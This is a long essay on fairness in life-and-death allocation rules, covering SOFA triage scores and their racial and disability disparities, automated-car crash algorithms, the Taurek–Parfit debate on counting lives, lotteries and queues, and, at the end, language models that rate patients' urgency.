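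*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (2021), by Roy, Showstark and colleagues, covers 2,554 people admitted to Yale's hospitals with COVID-19 between March and July 2020, whether or not they needed intensive care. This time the scores themselves differed, with 19% of Black patients and 13% of white patients reaching 6 or more within a day of admission. Yet 11% of the Black patients died, compared with 15% of the white patients, who were much older (a median of 75 against 62). After adjusting for age and other factors, the study found no significant difference in deaths. It included only 70 deaths among Black patients, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

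| Study | Patients | Black patients' scores | Black patients' deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 95,549 in intensive care | Same median as white patients | Fewer at the same score |
| Ashana and colleagues | 113,158 with sepsis or respiratory failure | Not compared in the abstract | Fewer than the score predicted |
| Roy and colleagues | 2,554 with COVID-19 | Higher | No significant difference after adjustment |

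A second analysis from Yale, by Tolchin and colleagues, covers nearly the same patients, so it adds detail more than confirmation. Black patients had 49% higher odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more, even after allowing for kidney disease and other chronic conditions, but Hispanic patients did not. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, from a different group, reports on 498 intensive care patients whom staff scored during a surge, in case they had to ration care. The proportion of Black patients who fell into the lowest priority group was nearly twice that of all other patients. That system also counted years of life saved, so the result can't be attributed to SOFA alone.

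### The creatinine problem

Creatinine, one of the six measurements, is a likely source of the error. Muscles produce it as waste and the kidneys remove it, so a high level in the blood usually means that the kidneys are working poorly. SOFA gives no points below 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, one point from 1.2 to 1.9, and four points from 5 upwards. The points are the same whether the kidneys failed last night or have worked poorly for ten years.

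Suppose two people arrive with equally bad pneumonia, and each has a total score of 5 before their kidneys are counted. One has a normal creatinine level. The other has had mild kidney disease for years and has a level of 1.5. That raises her score to 6 and moves her down to the second tier in Pennsylvania, although her kidneys are no worse than they were last month.

In Miller's data, 20.4% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 11.9% of white patients. Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney rating, but 9% higher odds than white patients with the same platelet rating, so the score doesn't always err in the same direction. Still, Ashana and colleagues found that leaving out creatinine reduced the racial error.

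The better-supported explanation for higher creatinine in Black patients is higher rates of diabetes and high blood pressure, which damage the kidneys. Both are more common among people with poor access to care. Some of the medical literature attributes the higher creatinine to greater muscle mass, but the evidence for this is weak.

If chronic kidney disease doesn't make a patient more likely to die of her present illness, SOFA is inaccurate, and someone who cares only about survival has good reason to correct it. If it does, the higher score is a correct prediction, and she would stay at the back of the queue under a more accurate formula. Poverty or neglect may have helped to cause her kidney disease, and better statistics can't settle whether it is acceptable to give her lower priority because of it.

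An algorithm can also make accurate predictions of the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes software that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the people selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

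The designers could fix much of this by making the software predict illness instead of cost, and it still wouldn't need data on anyone's race. Replacing SOFA is harder because it is already used to estimate something most people think relevant, the chance of surviving.

### Disabled patients

A stable disability can raise a SOFA score, just as chronic kidney disease can. The Glasgow Coma Scale gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. Someone with cerebral palsy who is fully alert but has never been able to speak gets 1 point for speech, for a total of 11 out of 15. SOFA converts that total into two points for brain failure, even though their brain function hasn't changed.

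*An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* (Zhu, Brenna and colleagues, 2022) raises a similar objection to the Clinical Frailty Score, which rates how much help people need with daily life. A wheelchair user who needs help dressing gets a worse score, even if her heart and lungs are healthy. The score is blind to who the patient is only in a very limited sense, because it measures something close to disability itself.

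Some plans excluded disabled people outright. A 2010 Alabama document allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". No survival data supported these exclusions, according to Bustillo and Perler in *Balancing Health Care Rationing and Disability Rights in a Pandemic*. Tennessee's plan excluded people with spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, if they needed help with daily activities. Bustillo and Perler also say that under former guidelines in Kansas, hospitals could take a ventilator from someone who used it for a chronic condition and give it to another patient.

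Disability organizations complained to the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The first case ended within days. HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) reports that Alabama agreed to remove the old document from its websites and not to use similar exclusions or strict age cut-offs. The Center for Public Representation's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Filed by CPR and Partners Sets National Precedent* (2020) counts nearly a dozen complaints nationwide.

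The later settlements went further than removing exclusions. HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) lists several changes:

- Hospitals would no longer consider a patient's long-term life expectancy.
- They would no longer lower a patient's priority because she was likely to need more resources or need them for longer.
- They would not give away a ventilator that a disabled patient had brought with her.
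- They would adjust the state's survival score where necessary to make it accurate for a patient with an underlying disability.

Arizona agreed to similar terms in 2021, including adjustments to its version of SOFA (Bazelon Center, 2021). The alert patient who can't speak would presumably no longer get the two extra points.

Utah's plan no longer considers how long a patient will need treatment, which could mean saving fewer lives. If one patient will need a ventilator for 20 days and two others will need it for 10 days each, one after the other, the same machine could save one life or two. Length of treatment is a physical quantity with an obvious connection to saving lives, but Utah dropped it as a criterion because it burdened patients whose disabilities slow their recovery.

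HHS closed the Alabama and Utah cases without finding that either state had broken the law. According to Hermsen and colleagues, no court has tested the office's informal guidance, so it is unclear how much of this the law requires.

### Who loses when a score leaves out age

Many states also removed age from their plans after the federal intervention, and Germany's short-lived triage statute banned its use. This protects older patients from a crude cut-off, but it makes the survival estimates much worse. Hermsen and colleagues tested SOFA on 7,660 adults who needed life support at 22 midwestern hospitals between 2020 and 2022. They chose their sample so that 90% of admissions were for people with COVID-19. They fitted their formulas to data from the Chicago area and checked them on data from around St. Louis.

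| Patients near St. Louis | Deaths SOFA predicted | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 13% | 5% |
| Over 80 | 14% | 31% |

A hospital using SOFA alone would treat these two groups as almost equally likely to survive. Younger patients would lose beds to older patients who were about six times as likely to die.

The researchers propose adding 0.26 points to the SOFA score for each year of age above 18. A 78-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 would then have 20.6 points, and a 28-year-old with a score of 10 would have 12.6. The younger patient would get priority despite having much worse organ failure. A 50-year difference in age adds 13 points, more than the distance from Pennsylvania's first tier to its fourth. Although age is formally only a predictor, in practice the formula would often come close to ranking patients by age.

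Adding age improved the predictions, but they were still a weak basis for choosing who lives. When an episode of life support that ended in death was compared with one that the patient survived, the fatal episode had the worse SOFA score only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With age included, it had the worse score 62% of the time. (The abstract gives 66%, which appears to be the figure for the Chicago hospitals.)

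Adding age reduced the racial error only slightly, even though Black patients tend to become critically ill at younger ages. Near St. Louis, SOFA predicted death in 13.6% of Black patients' episodes of life support and the version with age predicted 13.4%, but the actual figure was 12.0%. Hermsen and colleagues accept that adding race could in theory correct the remaining error, but they reject this for practical, political and legal reasons and want a better underlying score instead.

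### Bodies and sensors on the road

An automated car that ignores age makes a similar mistake about fragility, since the same impact is far more dangerous at 70 than at 20. The risk of injury also differs by sex. In 2019 Jason Forman and colleagues at the University of Virginia found that women wearing seat belts had 73% higher odds of serious injury than belted men in comparable frontal crashes. If a combined injury curve gives a risk of 10%, the true figures could be about 7.6% for men and 12.4% for women, but a planner that uses that curve treats the two risks as equal. Part of the difference may exist because safety engineers long relied on crash-test dummies modelled on an average man.

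A car also has to detect people before it can estimate their risk. Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on photographs of real streets in 2023. The detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults, and people with darker skin about 7.5 points more often than people with lighter skin. These were research detectors working from single images, and a commercial car that combines several cameras with radar or laser sensors may do much better. But if the sensors miss a pedestrian, the planner calculates her risk as zero, even if it would have weighed her injuries fairly.

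### Heavy cars and helmets

Software that uses injury models can also direct crashes towards people who are better protected. If a 1,000 kg car and a 2,500 kg car collide at a closing speed of 15 metres per second, the delta-v formula shows that the light car's velocity changes by 10.7 m/s and the heavy car's by 4.3 m/s. Software that minimizes harm will not always hit the heavier of two cars, however, because the harm also depends on the weight of the automated car.

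| Weight of the automated car | If it hits a 1,000 kg car | If it hits a 2,500 kg car |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | Other car 7.5 m/s, own car 7.5 m/s | Other car 4.3 m/s, own car 10.7 m/s |
| 2,500 kg | Other car 10.7 m/s, own car 4.3 m/s | Other car 7.5 m/s, own car 7.5 m/s |

Software that counts only harm to others hits the heavy car in both rows, and so does an automated delivery van with nobody inside. Software that counts only harm to its own occupants always hits the light one. The two cars' changes in velocity always add up to 15 m/s. If the software counts everyone and each car has one occupant, the total harm depends on how evenly the cars split that 15 m/s. At these speeds the injury curve is still getting steeper, so an even split does the least harm, and the software hits the car closest in weight to the one it is driving.

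The philosopher Patrick Lin objected in *Wired* in 2014 that a car programmed this way might target a Volvo SUV over a Mini Cooper, and so penalize people for buying a safe car. There is some case for directing more crashes at heavy cars, because they protect their occupants partly at other people's expense. But that argument doesn't justify penalizing people for having a better seat belt, which endangers nobody else.

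It has none for helmets either, as in Goodall's case of the two motorcyclists, which Lin also discusses. Suppose the crash would kill a rider without a helmet 10% of the time, and a helmet reduces this by 37%, the usual US government estimate, to 6.3%. The car picks the rider more likely to survive, and picks at random if both wear helmets or neither does. If half of all riders wear helmets, then in dilemmas of this kind:

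- A rider with a helmet is hit 75% of the time, and her risk of death is 0.75 × 6.3%, or about 4.7%.
- A rider without one is hit 25% of the time, and his risk of death is 0.25 × 10%, or 2.5%.

In these crashes, wearing a helmet nearly doubles a rider's risk. It would still make sense to wear one, because very few crashes involve such a choice. The rule's unfairness is therefore a bigger problem than the incentive it creates. But if the car ignores helmets and chooses at random when only one rider wears one, a rider dies in about 8.2% of crashes instead of 6.3%, or roughly two more deaths per hundred crashes. That increase seems worth accepting because these dilemmas are so rare.

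### Correcting errors without personal data

Designers who want to correct an unequal effect often need the information that a person-blind rule excludes. How much they need depends on the correction.

| Correction | What the rule must know about the patient |
|---|---|
| Leave out creatinine | Nothing more |
| Compare creatinine with the patient's usual level | Earlier blood tests |
| Ignore the speech rating for someone who couldn't speak before | Disability |
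| Add points for age | Age |
| Give Black patients a threshold two points higher | Race |
| Reserve some beds for people from deprived areas | Home address |

Researchers needed data on race to learn that leaving out creatinine would help. A hospital that had never recorded race could not have found the error. The people who test a person-blind rule therefore need information that the rule ignores when it decides. Hospitals could keep race in a separate file for such tests, where the triage software can't read it. This would address part of the dilemma without weakening the case for blindness much, though somebody could still misuse the file.

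Critics of colour-blind rationing think better testing isn't enough. They argue that keeping one set of thresholds for everybody is also a choice that needs justifying, and that it favours white patients who were already better off. If unequal housing, pay and medical care helped to damage a patient's kidneys, refusing her a ventilator because of that damage harms her a second time. Not all of these critics want thresholds that vary by race, which could encourage the false belief that races are biological groups. An alternative is to give extra priority to people from deprived neighbourhoods, whatever their race. *Rationing and Disability* (Hellman and Nicholson, 2021) proposes reserving some resources so that a plan can serve both efficiency and equity.

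A reserve has drawbacks too. An address is a rough guide to hardship, so a reserve would include wealthy residents of poor districts and miss poor residents of wealthy ones. A reserve could also reduce the number of survivors, depending on how many beds the hospital sets aside and how much lower the chances of survival are for the patients in them.

The sharpest dispute is about whether hospitals should compare chances of survival at all. In *Who Gets the Ventilator?* (2020), the law professor Bagenstos, who acted as counsel in several of the complaints, argues that American law generally forbids lowering a patient's priority because of an existing disability if she can benefit from treatment, unless the disability would soon kill her even with treatment. In his view, an employer can recognize that a blind person can't drive a bus safely without judging the value of blind people's lives,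 but deciding who benefits most from a ventilator depends on contested values, such as whether to count lives, years or quality of life.

Bagenstos also distrusts the predictions, because doctors make them under pressure and often think badly of life with a disability. In one study he cites, only 18% of emergency care providers thought they would be glad to be alive after a spinal cord injury, while 92% of people who had such an injury said they were. He also attributes the shortage to society's choice not to stockpile enough ventilators. Disabled people had too little say in the political process behind that choice, he argues, and shouldn't now bear its consequences.

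In *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*, Persad (2020) agrees that hospitals should ignore quality of life, but defends using medical evidence to save more lives and more years of life. He draws the opposite conclusion from the bus driver example, because an employer may consider conditions that make safe driving less likely, such as epilepsy, and not only those that make it impossible. Transplant programmes already consider the chance of survival. He adds that selecting patients at random still requires someone to decide who is eligible, and that prejudice is more likely to affect an unguided decision than a written score. He doesn't think the causes of the shortage justify saving fewer people once it exists.

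Persad further argues that evidence-based triage would probably save more disabled people than a random choice would, because disabled people differ greatly from one another and many have good chances. Simple arithmetic shows when this is true. Suppose a hospital must choose between pairs of patients. One patient in each pair has a disability that lowers her chance of survival to *b*, and the other has a higher chance, *a*. Let *d* be the proportion of the higher-chance patients who have some other disability. Per pair, triage saves *a* × *d* disabled people on average, and a coin toss saves half of (*a* × *d* + *b*). Triage does better for disabled people as a whole only if

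*d* > *b*/*a*.

If the survival chances are 80% and 10%, Persad's claim requires only one in eight of the higher-chance patients to be disabled. If the chances are 60% and 40%, it requires two-thirds. The claim is therefore plausible for large differences in survival and doubtful for small ones. Even when it holds, different disabled people benefit, and under strict triage no one in the lower-chance group gets the ventilator.

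Bagenstos's objection about values doesn't defeat the goal of saving the most lives, which people with very different views accept. His distrust of the predictions is better founded, at least for SOFA. If a hospital gives a bed to a patient who scores 5 over one who scores 6, it is relying on a difference that a long-standing kidney problem or an inability to speak could produce. It might do better to act only on large differences in well-tested predictions and to treat patients with similar chances as equals.

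## Whether numbers may count, and rules that measure no one

A hospital that treats patients with similar chances as equals must still decide whether to save the larger group when it cannot save everyone. Some philosophers deny that anyone has a duty to do so, and some rules for hospitals and cars avoid counting people altogether. Saving the larger group is the obvious answer, and a count of people looks like the most neutral quantity a rule could use, because it needs no injury curve or organ-failure score and adds exactly one for each person. The Sacco method's aim of maximizing survivors depends on counting people this way.

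### Three patients and one dose

Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, describes a case in which Alan, Bob and Christine will die without a medicine. Alan needs the whole supply, while Bob and Christine need only half each. All three would lose thirty-odd years of good life, and the person holding the medicine has no special tie to any of them. Most people would save Bob and Christine.

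Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argues that nobody has a duty to do so. His own example has five people against one, but he would say the same about fifty. Applied to Alan, his main argument runs:

1. If the medicine belonged to Alan, he would do nothing wrong by taking it himself.
2. If Alan may save himself, then anyone else who owned the medicine could also choose to save him, unless they had a special obligation to the others.
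3. So nobody has a duty to save Bob and Christine merely because there are two of them.

If Alan is told that two deaths are worse than one, Taurek thinks he can fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Bob loses his life whether or not Christine also loses hers, and nobody suffers both losses. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five and let one burn, because their value to him adds up. But he cares about people because each of them cares about their own fate. He therefore compares losses one person at a time, and finds no reason to favour either side. He would toss a coin to give all three an even chance.

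Taurek's position is more modest than it sounds. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points out that Taurek says he would toss a coin, not that everyone must. Taurek also doesn't think every choice is permissible. A rescuer who gives Bob half the medicine may not throw the other half away, because saving Christine too would leave no one worse off.

### Parfit's reply

In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Parfit rejects the second step. Alan may put his own life first because it is his own, and a bystander with nothing to lose doesn't have that reason. Many people think someone may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, but few would say that a bystander may save that man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts that the bystander may, but Parfit replies that the same reasoning would let a bystander relieve one stranger's minor pain and ignore another's agony. It seems better to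 give up the second step than to accept that.

Parfit also finds nothing mysterious in adding up harms. Someone who has fifty headaches suffers more in total than someone who has one, although she never feels all fifty at once. If fifty people have one headache each, the total is about the same, although no single person feels it. Anyone who denies that such totals matter morally would have to say that a million people suffering is no worse than one person suffering.

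He admits that the coin toss has some merit, since it gives everyone an equal chance, but he thinks other reasons outweigh it. Tossing a coin between saving one stranger's life and saving another's arm would also give both a chance, but hardly anyone would risk a life to do so. He concludes that saving the larger group already treats people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

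Muñoz argues that equality supports neither side. If Alan, Bob and Christine vote on who gets the medicine by majority rule, Bob and Christine win by two votes to one. Under unanimity rule, each voter has a veto, so no group can outvote Alan and the rescuer remains free to choose. Both rules treat the voters as equals, because the result stays the same if two voters swap preferences, but only majority rule lets an extra vote break a tie.

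Muñoz finds Taurek's view that numbers should not count close to incredible, but conjectures that no argument from premises both sides accept can settle the question. If that is right, a rule that counts people ignores who they are but still relies on a disputed value judgment.

### The added person

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger number without adding up anyone's losses. As Doggett presents their argument, only Alan and Bob need the medicine at first, and the rescuer may save either. Then Christine needs it too, and the rescuer can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. If the rescuer may still choose either option, Christine can complain that the decision is the same as it would have been without her. Scanlon holds that a moral principle must be one that no individual could reasonably reject, and he thinks Christine could reasonably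 reject a principle that allows this choice. Bob's claim balances Alan's, and Christine's breaks the tie in favor of saving her and Bob.

The philosopher Michael Otsuka objected to this in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (2000). According to *Saving the Greatest Number* (Brooks 2002), he argued that Christine's claim is no stronger than Alan's on its own and tips the balance only in combination with Bob's. The argument therefore relies on the claim of a group, which is a serious problem for Scanlon because he wanted to consider only the objections of individuals. In 2002 he admitted that this part of his book had seemed to him the least satisfactory, according to *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024). Relying on a group's claim is much less of a problem for a hospital or a carmaker, which can simply add the claims together.

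Another objection, from Doggett, is that even on Taurek's view Christine's arrival changes something, because the rescuer may now save her, and must if he saves Bob. This is true, but Christine could still complain that her arrival did nothing to make the rescuer choose her side.

Otsuka rejects Kamm and Scanlon's argument but doesn't agree with Taurek either. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, he shows that comparing people strictly one at a time can make a decision impossible. His example has four paralysed patients, but a smaller version works with three. Suppose Alan, Bob and Christine have lost the use of their fingers, and a doctor has two pills. Bob or Christine would regain the use of four fingers with one pill and no more with a second. Alan would regain the use of three with one pill and six with both.

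| Who gets the pills | Alan | Bob | Christine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Christine | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Alan and Bob | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Alan gets both | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Treating Bob and Christine is better than treating Alan and Bob, because Christine would gain four fingers from the pill and Alan only three. Treating Alan and Bob is better than giving Alan both pills, because Bob would gain four fingers from the second pill and Alan only three more. But giving Alan both pills is better than treating Bob and Christine, because Alan would gain six fingers and Bob and Christine only four each. Each option is worse than one of the others, so software that compared people this way would have no best option to choose.

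A doctor who refuses to add up gains could avoid the circle by also refusing to compare their sizes. But then she would have no duty to save one patient's life before sparing another from paralysis, which is even harder to believe than Taurek's conclusion. So the case for letting numbers count is strong, at least when someone has a medicine to hand out.

### Steering toward someone

If Alan doesn't get the medicine, he dies of his illness. In another case, the same three people are on a street. Bob and Christine are in the path of a car that cannot stop in time, and Alan is on the pavement. The car can brake in its lane and hit them both, or swerve and hit Alan. The choice is still between one person and two, but Alan is in no danger unless the car turns toward him.

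In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson discusses a similar case by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley driver rounds a bend and sees five workmen on the track. He can turn onto another track, where there is one person. As Hölzer explains, Foot thought that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. The driver will harm someone either way, so he may choose the lesser harm. Thomson imagined a bystander controlling the switch instead. On Foot's account, the bystander should leave it alone, because his duty not to kill one person is stricter than his duty to help five.

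Thomson thought it was permissible for the bystander to throw the switch, but not for anyone to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. She later gave up her view about the bystander. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair devised a traffic version of the footbridge case, in which an empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a tiny car carrying one passenger into its path. They would forbid this, but would let a car swerve to avoid a greater harm. Hölzer notes that nobody has found a widely convincing explanation of why the two cases differ, and suggests it may be better to stop treating redirection as an option.

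An automated car is more like Foot's driver than Thomson's bystander. The car itself endangers Bob and Christine, and its maker put it on the road, so hitting them is more than a failure to help. This makes swerving easier to justify than throwing the switch. But Alan still has a stronger complaint than he had about the medicine. He has done nothing to enter the car's path, and if cars may leave the road whenever that would kill fewer people, a pavement no longer protects people from traffic. The German rule against sacrificing uninvolved people reflects a similar concern. Alan's complaint is stronger still if Bob and Christine ignored a red light, because he would be harmed because of their mistake.

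### When the larger number is in everyone's interest

Taurek accepts one argument for counting people. He imagines a volcano erupting on an island, with a large crowd at the north end and a handful of people in the south. A Coast Guard captain has the only evacuation ship. If he owned it, he could go south to rescue his friends, but it belongs to the islanders, and each of them has an equal claim to it. He should therefore follow a policy that all of them could have accepted in advance. A public hospital or a traffic regulator is in much the same position.

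If nobody knows where they will be during an eruption, everyone has a reason to want the ship to go to the larger group. Suppose the only people are Alan, Bob and Christine, and each is equally likely to be the one who is alone. If the ship always goes to the larger group, each has a two-thirds chance of rescue, compared with one half if the captain tosses a coin. The policy improves everyone's chances in advance, as in the German ethics commission's argument for programming cars to reduce injuries, and nobody has to agree that two deaths are worse than one.

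The argument works only if people's positions really vary. Let *q* be the probability that a particular person will be in the larger group when the captain has to choose. Her chance of rescue is *q* if the ship always goes to the larger group, and one half if the captain tosses a coin. She therefore gains from counting only if

*q* > 1/2.

When each of the three is equally likely to be alone, *q* is 2/3. If Alan lives in the south and the others in the north, his *q* is 0, and he would be paying for a ship that would never rescue him first. Taurek compares this to asking people with low IQs to accept a policy of rescuing those with high IQs first. He thinks the southerners could insist on equal chances, lower premiums or some other benefit. Parfit agrees that charging them a full share would be unfair, but he would have the northerners pay it for them rather than have the captain toss a coin.

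Larger groups contain more people, so the average *q* across everyone in such emergencies is always above one half. But some people can still lose nearly every time, such as those who usually walk or cycle alone. In the medicine case, Alan may need the whole supply because of a lasting condition, and he would then lose in every shortage. Utah may have had similar patients in mind when it stopped lowering people's priority for needing more resources.

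A regulator could check for this by estimating *q* for different kinds of road users and patients. If *q* was well below one half for some group, the regulator couldn't honestly tell its members that counting was in their own interest. It could still defend the policy by arguing that it saves more lives, or compensate the group in other ways, for example by requiring cars to give lone cyclists more room in ordinary traffic.

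### What a lottery costs

A lottery gives some chance to people who would otherwise always lose. A coin toss between two groups ignores their size. The philosopher Jens Timmermann has proposed a weighted lottery, which *A New Taurek Problem* describes for Taurek's original case of one person against five. Each of the six gets a one-sixth chance of winning, so the group of five has a five-sixths chance.

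The expected number of survivors is 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 1 = 3 with the coin, and 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1 ≈ 4.33 with the weighted lottery.

| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 4.33 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 3 |

The coin therefore loses an average of two more lives than always saving the larger group would, and the weighted lottery loses two-thirds of a life more. For one person against *n*, the average extra loss is (*n* − 1)/2 lives with the coin and (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) with the weighted lottery. Against fifty people, this is 24.5 lives with the coin and about 0.96 with the weighted lottery. However large the group gets, the weighted lottery's average extra loss stays below one life, because the single person becomes less and less likely to win. In Alan's case,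 with only two people on the other side, the extra loss is half a life with the coin and a third with the weighted lottery.

Scanlon rejects even the weighted lottery. He argues, in a passage Doggett quotes, that the rescuer already gives Alan's claim its full weight by comparing it with the others, so there is no reason "to reshuffle the moral deck". Alan could reply that having his claim weighed is little comfort if he can never win. Parfit would answer that being in the smaller group is bad luck, and that leaving more to luck only moves the bad luck to someone else.

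Scanlon and Parfit have the better argument when people are sometimes in the larger group and sometimes in the smaller one, because a lottery then lowers everyone's chances in advance. If the same people are always in the smaller group, the weighted lottery is a reasonable compromise, and two-thirds of a life, on average, may not be too much to lose for it. When the groups are equal in size and everyone has the same chance of survival, a lottery loses no extra lives and is an excellent way to break the tie.

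A car could run a lottery in a few microseconds, but a lottery doesn't remove the objection to redirecting danger. If the car tossed a coin between Alan and the other two, it would drive onto the pavement half the time.

### Who reaches the queue first

First come, first served seems even simpler, because nobody has to count people or draw lots. In the medicine case, it can produce the same odds as Timmermann's lottery. Suppose Alan, Bob and Christine arrive at a pharmacy in random order. If Alan comes first, he takes all the medicine. If Bob or Christine comes first, that person takes half, and the other gets the rest, which is too little to help Alan. Alan survives one time in three, and Bob and Christine both survive two times in three. The pharmacist never compares group sizes, but the pair benefits from having two chances to be first.

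People rarely arrive in random order. Someone who lives near the hospital, owns a car, can leave work without losing a day's pay or has a doctor who recognises the symptoms tends to arrive sooner. Suppose two people fall ill at the same moment. The one in the city is equally likely to arrive at any time in the first two hours, and the one in the country at any time between one and three hours. The rural patient gets there first one time in eight. No hospital could openly run a lottery with those odds, but treating patients in order of arrival can produce them even if nobody records an address.

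A queue also favours people who fall ill early in an epidemic. Those who took care to avoid infection may get sick later, when the beds are full.

When several patients are waiting for the same free ventilator, a lottery would be fairer than going by order of arrival. The best defence of a queue is that it spares doctors from taking treatment away. Once Alan is on a ventilator, removing it to save someone else looks more like killing him than refusing it at the start would have. Germany's short-lived triage law protected patients already on treatment from this. That is a reason to leave Alan on the ventilator, but it doesn't show that he should have got it because he arrived ten minutes earlier.

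### Braking without swerving

For cars, the simplest rule is to brake hard and stay in lane. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, comes close to this. As Hölzer summarises it, a car may swerve to avoid an imminent collision only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
- It doesn't cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
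- It doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

A car that follows these conditions can move into an empty lane. It can't swerve into Alan, whether there are two people in its own lane or twenty. The first condition is less clear when the car would swerve into a wall. If swerving must be at least as safe as staying in the lane, both for the occupants and for everyone else, the car may never endanger the occupants to spare a pedestrian. If only the total risk matters, it may sometimes endanger them.

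The regulation applies to cars that can ask a human to take over, but Hölzer thinks this makes little practical difference in an emergency.

Davnall bases the case for braking on how tyres work. A tyre has limited grip, and the more of it a car uses to turn, the less it has left for slowing down. In a simple model, suppose the tyres can change the car's velocity by at most 7.8 m/s every second. If the car uses 5 m/s² of that to turn, it can brake at only √(7.8² − 5²), or about 6 m/s². Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s and Bob and Christine are 20 metres ahead.

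| | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 7.8 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |
| Sideways movement after 20 metres | None | About 3.7 metres |
| Speed at impact | 34 km/h | 46 km/h |

The swerve takes the car about one lane to the side, where it hits Alan with about 80% more energy than it would have after braking in a straight line. In the British crash sample, about 4% of pedestrians hit at around 35 km/h died, compared with 11% of those hit at 50 to 60 km/h. Hitting Bob and Christine would therefore cause about 0.08 expected deaths, and hitting Alan between 0.04 and 0.11. The extra speed could cancel the entire benefit of hitting one person instead of two.

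It probably wouldn't cancel out the benefit if five people were in the lane. Hitting all five at 34 km/h would cause about 0.2 expected deaths, roughly twice even the higher estimate for Alan. Davnall's claim that braking is always less risky therefore depends on the car's limited knowledge as well as its tyres, and better sensors would weaken it.

Hölzer likewise stresses uncertainty. A car that swerves may encounter someone its sensors missed, or frighten another driver into a sudden move. If the car leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. He concludes that braking should be the default until cars can manage these uncertainties. He adds that such dilemmas would most likely arise because somebody broke a traffic rule, and that it seems wrong to weigh the lives of people who obeyed the law against those of people who caused the danger.

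### A default also determines who is hit

A manufacturer decides more than whether its cars brake, even if it never writes a rule for crashes. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* points out that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable accident, whether its programmers planned the reaction or it follows from the way the car drives. If every car brakes in its lane, the people in front of it bear the danger and those on the pavement are mostly safe. The occupants also benefit, because the car never drives them into a wall to spare someone else.

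One defense of this result is that people in the road have accepted some risk or caused the emergency themselves. In effect, the default uses a person's position as a crude physical proxy for responsibility. A drunk adult who steps out from between parked cars is in the lane, but so is a four-year-old chasing a ball, or a woman on a pedestrian crossing whom the car detected too late. A rule based directly on responsibility would treat these people differently, but the car would need much more information about them.

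Nor, as Uhl (2022) argues, can a simple rule such as "hitting the brakes" settle how cars should distribute risk in ordinary driving.

None of these rules uses age, sex or occupation, yet they can lead to different people dying in the same situation. If Alan is on the pavement and the other two are in the road, a car that minimises the number of people it hits swerves into him. A car that tosses a coin swerves into him half the time, and a car that brakes in its lane never does. A regulator who chooses any of these rules takes a position on whether fairness requires equal chances, whether steering toward someone is worse than failing to steer away, and whether people in the road bear more responsibility for the danger than people beside it.

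One advantage of braking is that people who want to save the most lives and people who refuse to redirect danger onto a bystander can both support it, as long as cars can't reliably predict the result of a swerve. They will start to disagree when a car can tell with confidence that five people are ahead and only one is to the side.

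## Language models and triage software that weigh lives

A car that brakes in its lane needs no information about who is ahead. The Munich planner needs only quantities such as mass, speed and angle, plus whether someone is inside a vehicle. An inspector can read that list of inputs and see that age isn't on it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such list. It takes in text on any subject and computes an answer using billions of numerical settings, which its developers tuned by training it on huge amounts of human writing.

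Suppose an ambulance crew sends a hospital this note: "Woman, 34, no fixed address, can't walk, answers only in Spanish, breathing 8 times a minute, pulse 50, squeezes hand when asked." START would use four of these facts. A language model that rates her urgency processes the whole note, including her homelessness and her language. Its training text may have linked homelessness with exaggerated symptoms, or with a need for extra help, even if nobody at the company chose either association. Such associations are very hard to find by examining the model's settings, so researchers mostly test these models from the outside, by changing the text and comparing the answers.

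### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much language models value different lives. They gave a model two outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or some number from another, and asked which it preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question in both orders and then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y was as close as possible to

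Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more consistently the model prefers one outcome, the further apart the two averages are.

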